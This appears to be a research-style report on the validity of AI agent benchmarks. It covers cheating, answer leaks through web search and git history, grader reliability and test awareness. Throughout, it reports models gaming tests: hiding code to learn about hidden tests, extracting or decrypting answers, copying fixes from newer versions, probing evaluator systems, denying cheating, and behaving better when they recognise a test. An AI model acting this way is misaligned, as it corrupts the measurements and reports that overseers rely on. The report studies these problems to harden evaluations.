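Cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

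METR checks its runs for such behaviour. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores, according to METR. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the agent cheated.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. Its 50% time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating runs:

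| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

An agent's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator scores runs in which it cheats. Suppose an agent attempts a task six times and succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator drops the runs with cheating, and 83% if cheating counts as success.

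Counting runs where the agent cheated as failures may underestimate the agent, because it might have succeeded without cheating. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Dropping them can bias the sample. If the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are mostly ones where honest work was going well.

The differences are so large partly because METR has few long tasks. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so 71 and 270 hours are extrapolations. Rescoring a few runs can change them greatly. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

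The effect was smaller for GPT-5.4. According to gentic.news, its horizon was 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours with cheating counted as success. The two figures still differ by more than a factor of two, which is comparable to the uncertainty METR attributes to its choice of tasks.

Human review of flagged runs can correct false accusations of cheating, but it can't find cheating in runs that nobody flagged. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every case of successful cheating it reported, but it warns that its automated search may have missed others. AISI treats its automated counts as lower bounds for the same reason.

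Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of exploit cases where the model's reasoning was visible, so a monitor that relied on such justifications would have missed the other 28%.

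### Keeping the tests out of reach

The most effective remedy in these studies is to remove opportunities to exploit the grader. Thaman compared an ordinary test environment with a hardened one, which restricted access to files, protected the grading material, varied intermediate outputs and checked each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task success rate barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The measures worked best together. Protecting the grading material alone cut exploits by 41.5%, and restricting file access alone cut them by 36.9%.

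*EdgeBench* keeps its hidden tests in the judge's container, where the agent can't read them. The judge also enforces waiting periods between submissions. At fixed intervals, the system scores a copy of the agent's work without showing the agent the result, so the evaluator can follow its progress without giving it more feedback. The agent can still learn about the tests from the feedback it does receive, so the evaluator needs fresh tests or seeds for the final score.

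Comparing public and hidden scores can also reveal reward hacking. In BaitBench's two numerical prediction tasks, the median error was 1.005 higher on the hidden data than on the public data in runs judged to be reward hacking, but only 0.012 higher in the others. The judges had seen these scores, so the comparison doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show that the flagged runs produced results that failed on new data.

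The isolation also has to cover the evaluator's other systems. AISI once accidentally set up a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve. The model being tested tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Telling agents not to cheat

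Instructions take much less work to add than a new environment takes to build, but their effect varies. BaitBench's rule against shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, four models showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 8.3 points higher with the rule. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment didn't reduce reward hacking. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, 56.3% involved reward hacking with this request and 55.6% without it.

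A stricter instruction worked better on cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks with three prompts. Without any rule against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, often by finding published solutions online. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs.

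The larger effect may come from the more specific rules. A forbidden web search is easier to recognise than a statistical method that uses the data improperly. Even so, four models cheated more with the strictest prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own systems. Clear rules still make a test fairer, because an agent that breaks them can't have misunderstood what the task allows. But an evaluator has to check whether the agent followed them.

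### Repairs after release

Benchmark teams can also fix weak tests after agents or auditors find them. Rajan reports that developers repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks for SWE-bench Pro V2 in 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes per repaired or removed task. When Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong solution.

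Repairing a grader can also make it reject correct solutions. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of those tests rejected the reference solution. An AI judge then assessed whether the tests blocked the exploits. It said they did in 61 cases that Rajan could check by running the tests, and it was wrong in 30 of them. The judge reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one of them was.

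Running the code is a much better check. Each new test should accept the reference solution and reject the exploit it was written to catch. Rajan applied this rule and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data. As with frozen environments, though, a test that accepts the reference solution can still reject other valid solutions, so a repair team should try it on several of those too.

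Some graders already resist exploits well. In Rajan's audit, an AI agent tried to find exploits in 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science and succeeded on none. But an audit tests a grader only against the attacker used, and stronger models can find more exploits. Sonnet 5.5 found them in more than twice as many SWE-bench Verified tasks as Sonnet 4. Evaluators therefore need to repeat their audits when stronger models arrive, and give the attacker at least as much time and feedback as the agents they plan to test will get.

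## Answers found through search and files

Even if an evaluator hides the tests from an agent, the score can be misleading because the answer may be available elsewhere. In training contamination, the model saw the answer before the test, usually because the benchmark was in its training data. In search-time contamination, the agent finds the answer during the run, for example on a website or in a file on its own machine. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the latter term for agents that search the web, but coding agents can have the same problem without searching the web.

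Three common checks for training contamination don't detect an answer found during a run:

- **Release dates.** A model can't have trained on a benchmark that appeared after its training data ended. But an agent with internet access can read that benchmark today.
- **Overlap with training text.** Developers search the training data for passages that match test questions. This tells them nothing about the pages an agent will open during the test.
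- **Canary strings.** Benchmark designers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training. The string doesn't stop a search agent from reading the page. Han and colleagues also found copies of two benchmarks from which somebody had removed it.

Search agents can also answer from memory, and a record of their searches won't show it. The BrowseComp benchmark has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them with all its search tools removed. Some of those answers may come from general knowledge rather than from the benchmark itself, but either way the model didn't need to search for them.

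### Copies of the benchmark on the web

Researchers share many benchmarks, with their answers, on the website Hugging Face. Han and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions) and checked every link the agents retrieved. The agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 2% to 4% on GPQA and about 1% on SimpleQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found the official one and submitted that instead.

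To test whether the copies on Hugging Face had raised scores, Han and colleagues blocked the site and asked the affected questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if this means 15 percentage points rather than a relative drop, the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall by only about half a point. The true effect may be larger, because the check recognised only Hugging Face links with the benchmark's name in the address.

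In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also looked at the content of the pages. They tested mainly one agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions, and used a language model to judge whether a page revealed the answer. The agent saw the answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark whose exam questions circulate on revision sites and forums, but to only 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA.

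These leaks raised the MedMCQA score by much less than 24 points, because the agent could answer most of the questions anyway. It scored 72% without web search and more than 95% on questions whose answers it had seen. If it would have got 72% to 85% of those questions right without seeing the answers, the leaks added roughly two to six points.

Wang and colleagues put the largest score inflation at 4%, on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate is weak because it matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where no suspicious link came up (20.8%), and the questions without suspicious links may have been harder. The detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two percentage points to the overall score.

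The effect was also small when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. In a correction to the model's system card, the document that reports its test results, Anthropic said it had flagged 11 answers that a multi-agent version reached in unintended ways. When it blocked the pages with the leaks and reran those questions, eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single-agent version, an improved check found three unintended solutions that the original had missed, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

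Long runs could have much higher rates, because an agent that searches more has more chances to find the answer. If each search had an independent 1% chance of finding it, the agent would find it in 5% of runs with five searches and 99% of runs with 500. Searches within a run are related, so the real increase would be slower. None of these studies measured the increase by giving agents the same questions and different numbers of searches.

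### Later versions of the same code

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks take a bug that programmers have already fixed, restore the project to the version just before the fix, and ask the agent to repair it. Every later version of the project therefore contains the answer, and an agent may be able to reach one in several ways:

- **Version history.** Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, stores a project's history in the project folder. If someone downloaded the project after the fix, that history can include the fix even when the visible files are older. Blocking the internet doesn't remove it.
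- **Code-hosting websites.** Sites such as GitHub show the latest code and often the discussion that led to the fix.
- **Package downloads.** CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, found that o3 had installed the newest version of a library it was supposed to repair and read the code.
- **Stray files.** CAISI once accidentally left the solution to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file, and agents found it there.

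*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such leaks in a small audit on SWE-bench Pro. With the full version history and open internet access, an agent using the model Qwen3.8-27B solved 39 of 60 trials, or 65%. It used a leak in 19 of those successes. Seventeen of these runs found the real fix in the version history and seven fetched source code over the network, so some did both. When Liu and colleagues removed the later history and blocked the network, the agent solved 30 of 60 trials, or 50%, and the audit found no use of leaks.

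The 15-point difference is imprecise because there were so few trials. If the trials were independent, its 95% interval would run from slightly below zero to about 32 points. But other audits found differences of similar size. Liu and colleagues describe an audit by the coding-software company Cursor, in which a leading model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Closing both routes lowered that model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog post, reports a 21.48-point gap between the model GLM-5.2's scores on the ordinary benchmark and on a hardened version.

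CAISI found far lower rates when it searched its own past evaluations. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded by finding the answer in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench's hacking puzzles and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The rates were probably lower partly because the late-2025 review included many older and weaker models. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded this way.

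Weaker models seem to gain less from a leak. Liu and colleagues saw much less of this behaviour in a nine-billion-parameter model than in the larger one. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a coding agent and found that the agent's score fell slightly when it could use git freely, apparently because it was not good at exploiting the history. A leak can therefore raise scores and also exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models.

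Training can teach models to look for leaked answers. When Liu and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model without removing the later history, the share of runs that looked at it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 training steps. A model that has learned this habit may keep it when there is nothing to find. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks with no internet access and no later history, and nearly every model still searched for the answer. The searches usually began after an honest attempt stalled and were rare on easy problems.

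This suggests agents will look for answers more often in long, difficult runs, where they have more time to get stuck. But Gui's definition of cheating is broad enough to include looking through the machine's installed libraries, which a programmer might also do for ordinary reasons.

### Would the agent have succeeded anyway?

An agent that finds the answer may not have needed it. Three of these audits measured what happened once the leaks were closed:

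| Model and benchmark | Successes that used a leak | Successes lost without the leak | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, SWE-bench Pro | 19 of 60 trials | 9 of 60 | 47% |
| Leading model in Cursor's audit, SWE-bench Pro | About 55 per 100 tasks | About 14 per 100 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (multi-agent), BrowseComp | 11 answers | 3 answers | 27% |

By this rough measure, the agents could have solved half to three quarters of these tasks without the leak. The true share might be higher in the coding audits, because blocking the network also removes legitimate help. Chance differences between runs make all three figures uncertain.

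In the audit by Liu and colleagues, counting every run that used a leak as a failure would give a score of 33%, compared with the 50% the agent scored under isolation. Rerunning the affected tasks without the leak, as Anthropic did for its multi-agent version, gives a better estimate. Reruns take little time and compute for a few questions, but a lot when each run takes days.

### When looking things up is part of the job

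Programmers often consult documentation, and one who finds that a newer version of a library fixes a bug can sensibly copy the fix. Whether a model doing the same invalidates a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. CAISI's *Background* to its review therefore defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke a written rule or knew it was doing anything wrong.

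Finding a published fix weakens a benchmark score as evidence that an agent can repair bugs nobody has solved before. It counts as a success if the claim is that the agent can get software working by any legitimate means. Even then, the score can mislead, because every task in the benchmark has a published answer and most real tasks may not. An agent that repairs 90% of bugs when it can find a fix online and 50% when it can't would score 90% on such a benchmark. In a company where one bug in ten has a published fix, it would repair only 54%.

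Cutting off internet access removes both leaked answers and legitimate help. In Han and colleagues' experiments, one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam roughly tripled when it could search. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of the gain. The rest came from other pages, some with useful background and others perhaps with leaked answers, and the experiment couldn't show how much each contributed.

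Strict rules also forbid ordinary work. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) gave agents no web access, even though some bug reports linked to further details. It also counted a successful run as a failure if the agent had used either of two common commands for viewing a project's history. Gui treats browsing the history as honest work, so the same run could pass one evaluation and fail the other.

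A narrower rule on what agents may look up can keep the task closer to real work. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with a known vulnerability, CAISI used to bar agents from looking up any further details of the vulnerability. It now lets them download the software's source code, as a human researcher would, but still bars them from looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it.

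### Blocking, allowlists and frozen copies

The safest way to protect a score is to block the network completely and remove any later history, but some tasks then stop working. Liu and colleagues excluded nine of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because their tests needed the internet. Ding and colleagues picked 11 tasks that seemed likely to cause problems when graded offline. When they simply switched the network off, even the reference solution failed on eight of them.

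An allowlist lets agents visit selected websites and blocks the rest. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline but allows package installation and some approved websites in cybersecurity tests. Agents in the cybersecurity tests had used the internet for legitimate purposes, such as reading documentation and looking up the factors of large numbers in codebreaking puzzles.

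An approved package service can still leak the answer, because it may offer the newest version of the project being repaired, which can contain the fix. In one set-up, Ding and colleagues supplied the packages a solution needed but left out the project itself. A blocklist, which bars known bad sites and allows everything else, gives weaker protection because copies of the answer can appear on sites it doesn't cover.

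Evaluators also need to test the isolation. Liu and colleagues' method for removing later history could fail without warning, and it was missing from one earlier training run for 240 steps before they noticed. They now check directly that no links to later versions remain. Before the run starts, they also test whether each environment can reach certain forbidden addresses, and they stop the run if any are reachable.

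For tasks that need a search engine, evaluators can use a frozen copy of part of the web. Every agent then searches the same pages, and evaluators can remove those that contain the answers. But an agent can reach only the saved pages, so a good but unexpected search may find nothing. The evaluators' search engine may also differ from the one the agent would normally use.

Filtering search results by date is easier but less exact. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA but hardly changed on GPQA. The filter depends on correct dates in the search index, and it doesn't exclude answers to old exam questions that were already online before the benchmark existed.

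### Fresh and private tasks

New questions reduce both kinds of contamination. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions about facts published in the 90 days before it was built. Every agent scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the earlier rankings no longer predicted the results well. The new questions may also be harder, so contamination and memory may not explain the whole drop.

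New tasks soon go stale, so evaluators have to keep writing more. This is manageable for short questions but much harder for project-sized tasks, which are already scarce. Scores from different years' tasks are also hard to compare unless the evaluator can show that the two sets are equally difficult.

Keeping tasks private makes them useful for longer, but it isn't enough if the agent can access the answers. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* (Rajendhran) describes a benchmark that the software company Superconductor built from changes to its own code. Agents recovered the solutions from the version history and from the company's records of proposed changes. Dong and colleagues warn of two similar leaks inside companies. The answers may be in the search index that the agent uses, and developers may later train a model on the evaluation logs, which would contaminate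 its training data with the private test.

### Checking the record after a run

When a task requires open internet access, the evaluator can let agents search, then check what the agents found. Kirgis and colleagues argue that such checks remain necessary even on well-designed benchmarks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. Checks can also reveal differences in set-up. CAISI learned from published records that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without.

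CAISI has several language models read each record and rate their confidence that the agent cheated. NIST's published results include cases with an average rating of at least 5 out of 10. The models were more reliable when they could see the task's intended solution.

These checks miss some leaks. On questions that people had also labelled by hand, the detector Wang and colleagues used raised no false alarms but missed one in six leaked answers.

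Publishing the logs lets outsiders look for leaks that the evaluator missed. After users discovered the problem with version history in SWE-bench, they could use the public logs to estimate its effect on past results. But Han and colleagues point out that published logs can spread the questions and answers, which makes the next test easier to contaminate.

### The same test a year later

Leaked answers tend to accumulate online as people repost the benchmark, discuss its questions and publish solutions, whereas many other changes to websites only add noise. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a test with internet access is no longer comparable a year later, because agents can find more information than before.

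For example, an agent might find the answers to 3% of a benchmark's questions online and get half of the others right, for a score of 51.5%. If it can find 10% of the answers a year later, the same agent scores 55%. On a chart of scores over time, this would look like progress of 3.5 points, although the agent hasn't improved. A newer model may gain even more, because it could also have seen some of the answers in training.

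If the old model is still available, running it again alongside the new one shows how much of the rise in scores comes from the web. The newer agent may still score higher partly because it is better at finding leaked answers. To rule that out, the evaluator has to compare the two on tasks whose answers neither can find.

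## From test scores to real work

Even when the grader is accurate, the environment is stable and the agent can't access the answers, a score may be a poor guide to how useful the agent would be outside the test. Benchmark designers choose tasks that a grader can check, and real work includes a lot that is hard to check. Few people would expect a model to do well in a laboratory job just because it can answer GPQA-Diamond's science questions, but they are more willing to draw such conclusions from a week-long software project because it looks like real work.

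### Code that passes its tests

Software tests check what a program does, but they usually don't check whether its code is readable, documented, and consistent with the project's conventions. In open-source projects, maintainers judge those qualities when they review each proposed change, called a pull request, and decide whether to merge it.

Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR (2026) asked four active maintainers to review AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three account for 95 of its 500 problems. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

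Maintainers' decisions depend partly on taste. To measure this, the team included 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The team therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted for 34% of the problems would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers than by automated tests (standard error 2.7). Without the correction, the gap was 35 points.

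The 68% figure is based on 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The model with a corrected score of 50% could therefore have a true score anywhere from 43% to 63%. Whitfill and colleagues did not include this uncertainty in their error bars.

Some rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. The later step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

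It is unclear whether the gap between automated scores and maintainers' scores is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When the team included only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, maintainers' scores rose faster than automated scores.

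The agents also had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after review, so the study doesn't show that agents are unable to write acceptable code. The maintainers had no access to the projects' usual automatic checks, but they also ignored missing tests, which helped the agents.

All the models date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended a different benchmark two weeks earlier because of contamination. Contamination probably doesn't explain the gap, though, because a model that had memorised the merged fix should have done well with the maintainers too.

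### Larger changes to larger projects

An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), used 18 bigger tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the hidden tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's solutions, one per task, and looked for five kinds of problem:

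| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

None of the 15 solutions was ready to merge, and each had at least three of the five problems. Not counting problems with the main function, solutions that passed the tests had about as many problems as those that failed.

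The agent's 38% pass rate is close to what would be expected on tasks of this length, given METR's time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The automatic tests were therefore probably no harder to pass than those in METR's usual tasks. The extra failures came from requirements the tests didn't cover.

A solution that needs more work can still save time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. This is a rough estimate by people who hadn't written the original code, and it leaves out the time a programmer would spend reading the agent's work to find out what was wrong.

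The sample is very small. None of the four solutions that passed was acceptable, but the true share of passing solutions that are acceptable could still be as high as 53%. In a comment on METR's forum post about the study, David Rein of METR advised against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The two projects also have unusually strict standards.

Still, comparing the two studies suggests that hidden quality problems may become more common as tasks get larger. The human versions of the patches changed about 17 lines on average in the maintainer study and more than 500 in the earlier study. The maintainers would have accepted about half of the small passing patches, while METR's researchers accepted none of the larger ones. The studies used different models, reviewers and standards, so size may not be the reason. Missing tests can't explain the difference, because every solution in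 the earlier study had at least two other problems.

If size matters, pass rates may overstate usefulness more on project-sized benchmarks than on small repairs. MirrorCode's tests, for example, would pass a program even if no engineer could maintain it.

### Messy tasks

Real work differs from tests in messiness as well as code quality. The goal may be unclear, other people's actions matter, mistakes may be permanent, and feedback may arrive too late to help. METR's original time-horizon paper from 2025 listed 16 such properties and scored each task by how many it had. Its tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

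Agents did worse on messier tasks, even after METR allowed for task length. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. The correlation was fairly weak, and messier tasks may also have been harder in ways METR didn't list. Success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, so messiness seemed to delay progress without stopping it.

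The estimate that each point of messiness lowers success by eight percentage points can't be applied to most real jobs. A job with 12 messiness points has almost nine more than METR's average task, so its predicted success rate would be about 70 percentage points lower. For an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of the same length and average messiness, the prediction would be below zero. Evaluators need data from messier tasks to know how agents perform on such jobs.

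Benchmark designers can also easily remove messiness by accident when they turn real work into a test. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI points out that open-source contributors and maintainers often settle the details of a change through long discussions. If a designer keeps only the first description and the final tests, the task may be unclear and the grader too strict. Adding the missing details makes the task fair, but the agent no longer has to find out what people want.

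### Success rates inside companies

AI companies can see how well their agents do the work that employees assign them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. An average would be a poor guide to performance on any of these tasks. Horizons also vary by type of work, and are far shorter for visual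 computer use than for software.

A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. METR's latest figure for the best models is about a working week, around 15 times as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) finds an even larger gap at 80% reliability. Naam's estimates of the models' METR horizons, based on Epoch AI's capability index, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

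These ratios may exaggerate the difference in ability for at least two reasons. One is that METR and OpenAI may measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and it found in its original paper that such people took five to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve the same issues. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the time its own researchers need, this difference alone could account for most of a 15-fold gap.

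The other is that some assigned tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam also discusses. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, and the agent's success on the rest follows METR's curve with a slope of 1. The agent's 50% horizon falls by only 30%, but its 80% horizon falls to a quarter of its former length. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon falls to a tenth. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

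The internal figures are relevant under either explanation. A company that wants to know how much work it can hand over cares about unclear and impossible tasks too, because its agents will receive them. But the figures can't show how much of the gap comes from the agents and how much from the tasks.

Another way to measure usefulness is to study people working with agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

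Random assignment helps separate the effect of the model from differences between people. Participants can also correct an agent or ask it to try again, as they would at work. But the pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, so it can't show whether Fable 5 would give the same advantage on messier research.

### METR's judgment tasks

Newsroom America describes two of the judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared the models' performance with people's.

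METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring the arguments. But METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard without being good enough for METR to use.

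The designs are judged by whether an expert would find them useful. Interpreting those judgments requires a human baseline, because experts reject human work too. In the maintainer study, maintainers rejected a third of the human patches. A run of rejections would be strong evidence that the models are worse than human researchers if METR's staff would find most human designs useful, but weak evidence if they would find only one in ten useful.

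Comparing models with people on the arguments avoids that problem, but philosophers disagree about which arguments are good. A scorer's performance therefore depends on whose opinions the evaluator treats as correct. People with the same training as the reference group might do better partly because they share its views.

The gap suggests that progress on software tasks hasn't fully carried over to judgment. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to verify. In a separate assessment of agents inside AI companies, METR (2026) found them much weaker at strategic judgment and anticipating adversaries than at software work that is easy to check.

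Two tasks can't represent every kind of research decision, so the results don't show that models lack good judgment in general. The results also don't give a rate of progress, because the labels don't measure how large an improvement it is to move from clearly below the bar to just above it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Experts and AI judges as graders

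When no automatic test can assess a piece of work, evaluators usually ask experts to judge it. OpenAI did this for GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers 44 occupations and includes tasks such as writing a legal brief or preparing a financial model. The tasks took experienced professionals about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation then compared a model's work with the professional's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

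The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Two graders who picked at random would agree on about half of the comparisons if there were no ties, so the five-point difference is larger than it sounds.

Suppose every comparison has a correct answer, ties don't occur, and graders make their mistakes independently. If two experts agree 71% of the time, each would have to be right about 82% of the time. The automated grader would be right about 75% of the time. A majority vote among three experts would be right about 92% of the time, so paying for several reviews can make the grading much more accurate.

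Unreliable graders also move results towards an even split. If a model's work is truly better than the professional's in 20% of comparisons, experts with 82% accuracy would prefer it in about 31%, and the automated grader would prefer it in 35%. Both weak models and models that are much better than people therefore look closer to human performance than they are.

The mistakes of AI judges are also less likely to be independent than those of a panel of experts. One model judging a thousand reports may favour the same polished style every time. Experts are biased too, but in different ways, so some of their biases can cancel out across a panel.

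Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs an automated version of GDPval called GDPval-AA. Models do the tasks as agents, and an AI judge compares their work in pairs. This makes it practical to test many new models. But the ranking only compares models with each other, so the top model could still be worse than a professional. Whitfill and colleagues suspect that the gap they found between test scores and usefulness also applies to GDPval-AA.

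Longer work is harder for both experts and AI judges to assess. An expert can read a short answer carefully, but checking a week's work may require running the code or tracing figures back to their sources. A reviewer without time for this may grade only the summary. An AI judge can read much more, but its context window is limited, and it can miss a false figure that only an outside check would reveal. For long tasks, evaluators should therefore measure agreement between judges again, using work as long as that in the test.

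### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or suspects, that it is in a test. This threatens validity if the model then behaves differently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 records from tests and real use and asked which were which. They scored the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Models and people did better on records of agents than on ordinary conversations.

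A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested during one, though models sometimes say that they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model commented on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved more often in some scenarios.

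Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They edited models' written reasoning to describe the situation as either a test or real. The models secretly broke rules less often when their reasoning described it as a test, so their good behaviour in the original tests was partly a response to being tested.

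### Do longer tests give more away?

A long simulation gives a model more chances to detect something artificial, such as an empty inbox, colleagues who always reply within seconds, or a company whose history goes back only a few days. Later clues can also confirm earlier signs that the setting is simulated.

Claude Opus 4.6 did something like this on BrowseComp. Anthropic reported two runs in which the model, after long and unsuccessful searches, identified its question as a likely benchmark question, partly because it was unusually difficult. The model then worked out which benchmark it was, and found and decrypted the answers.

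Longer tests could instead be harder for a model to recognize as tests. Many short safety tests present a contrived dilemma within a few paragraphs. A longer test can place the same decision among hours of ordinary work on real code, where it may stand out less. Real jobs also contain strange details, so a model that treats every oddity as a sign of testing would often be wrong.

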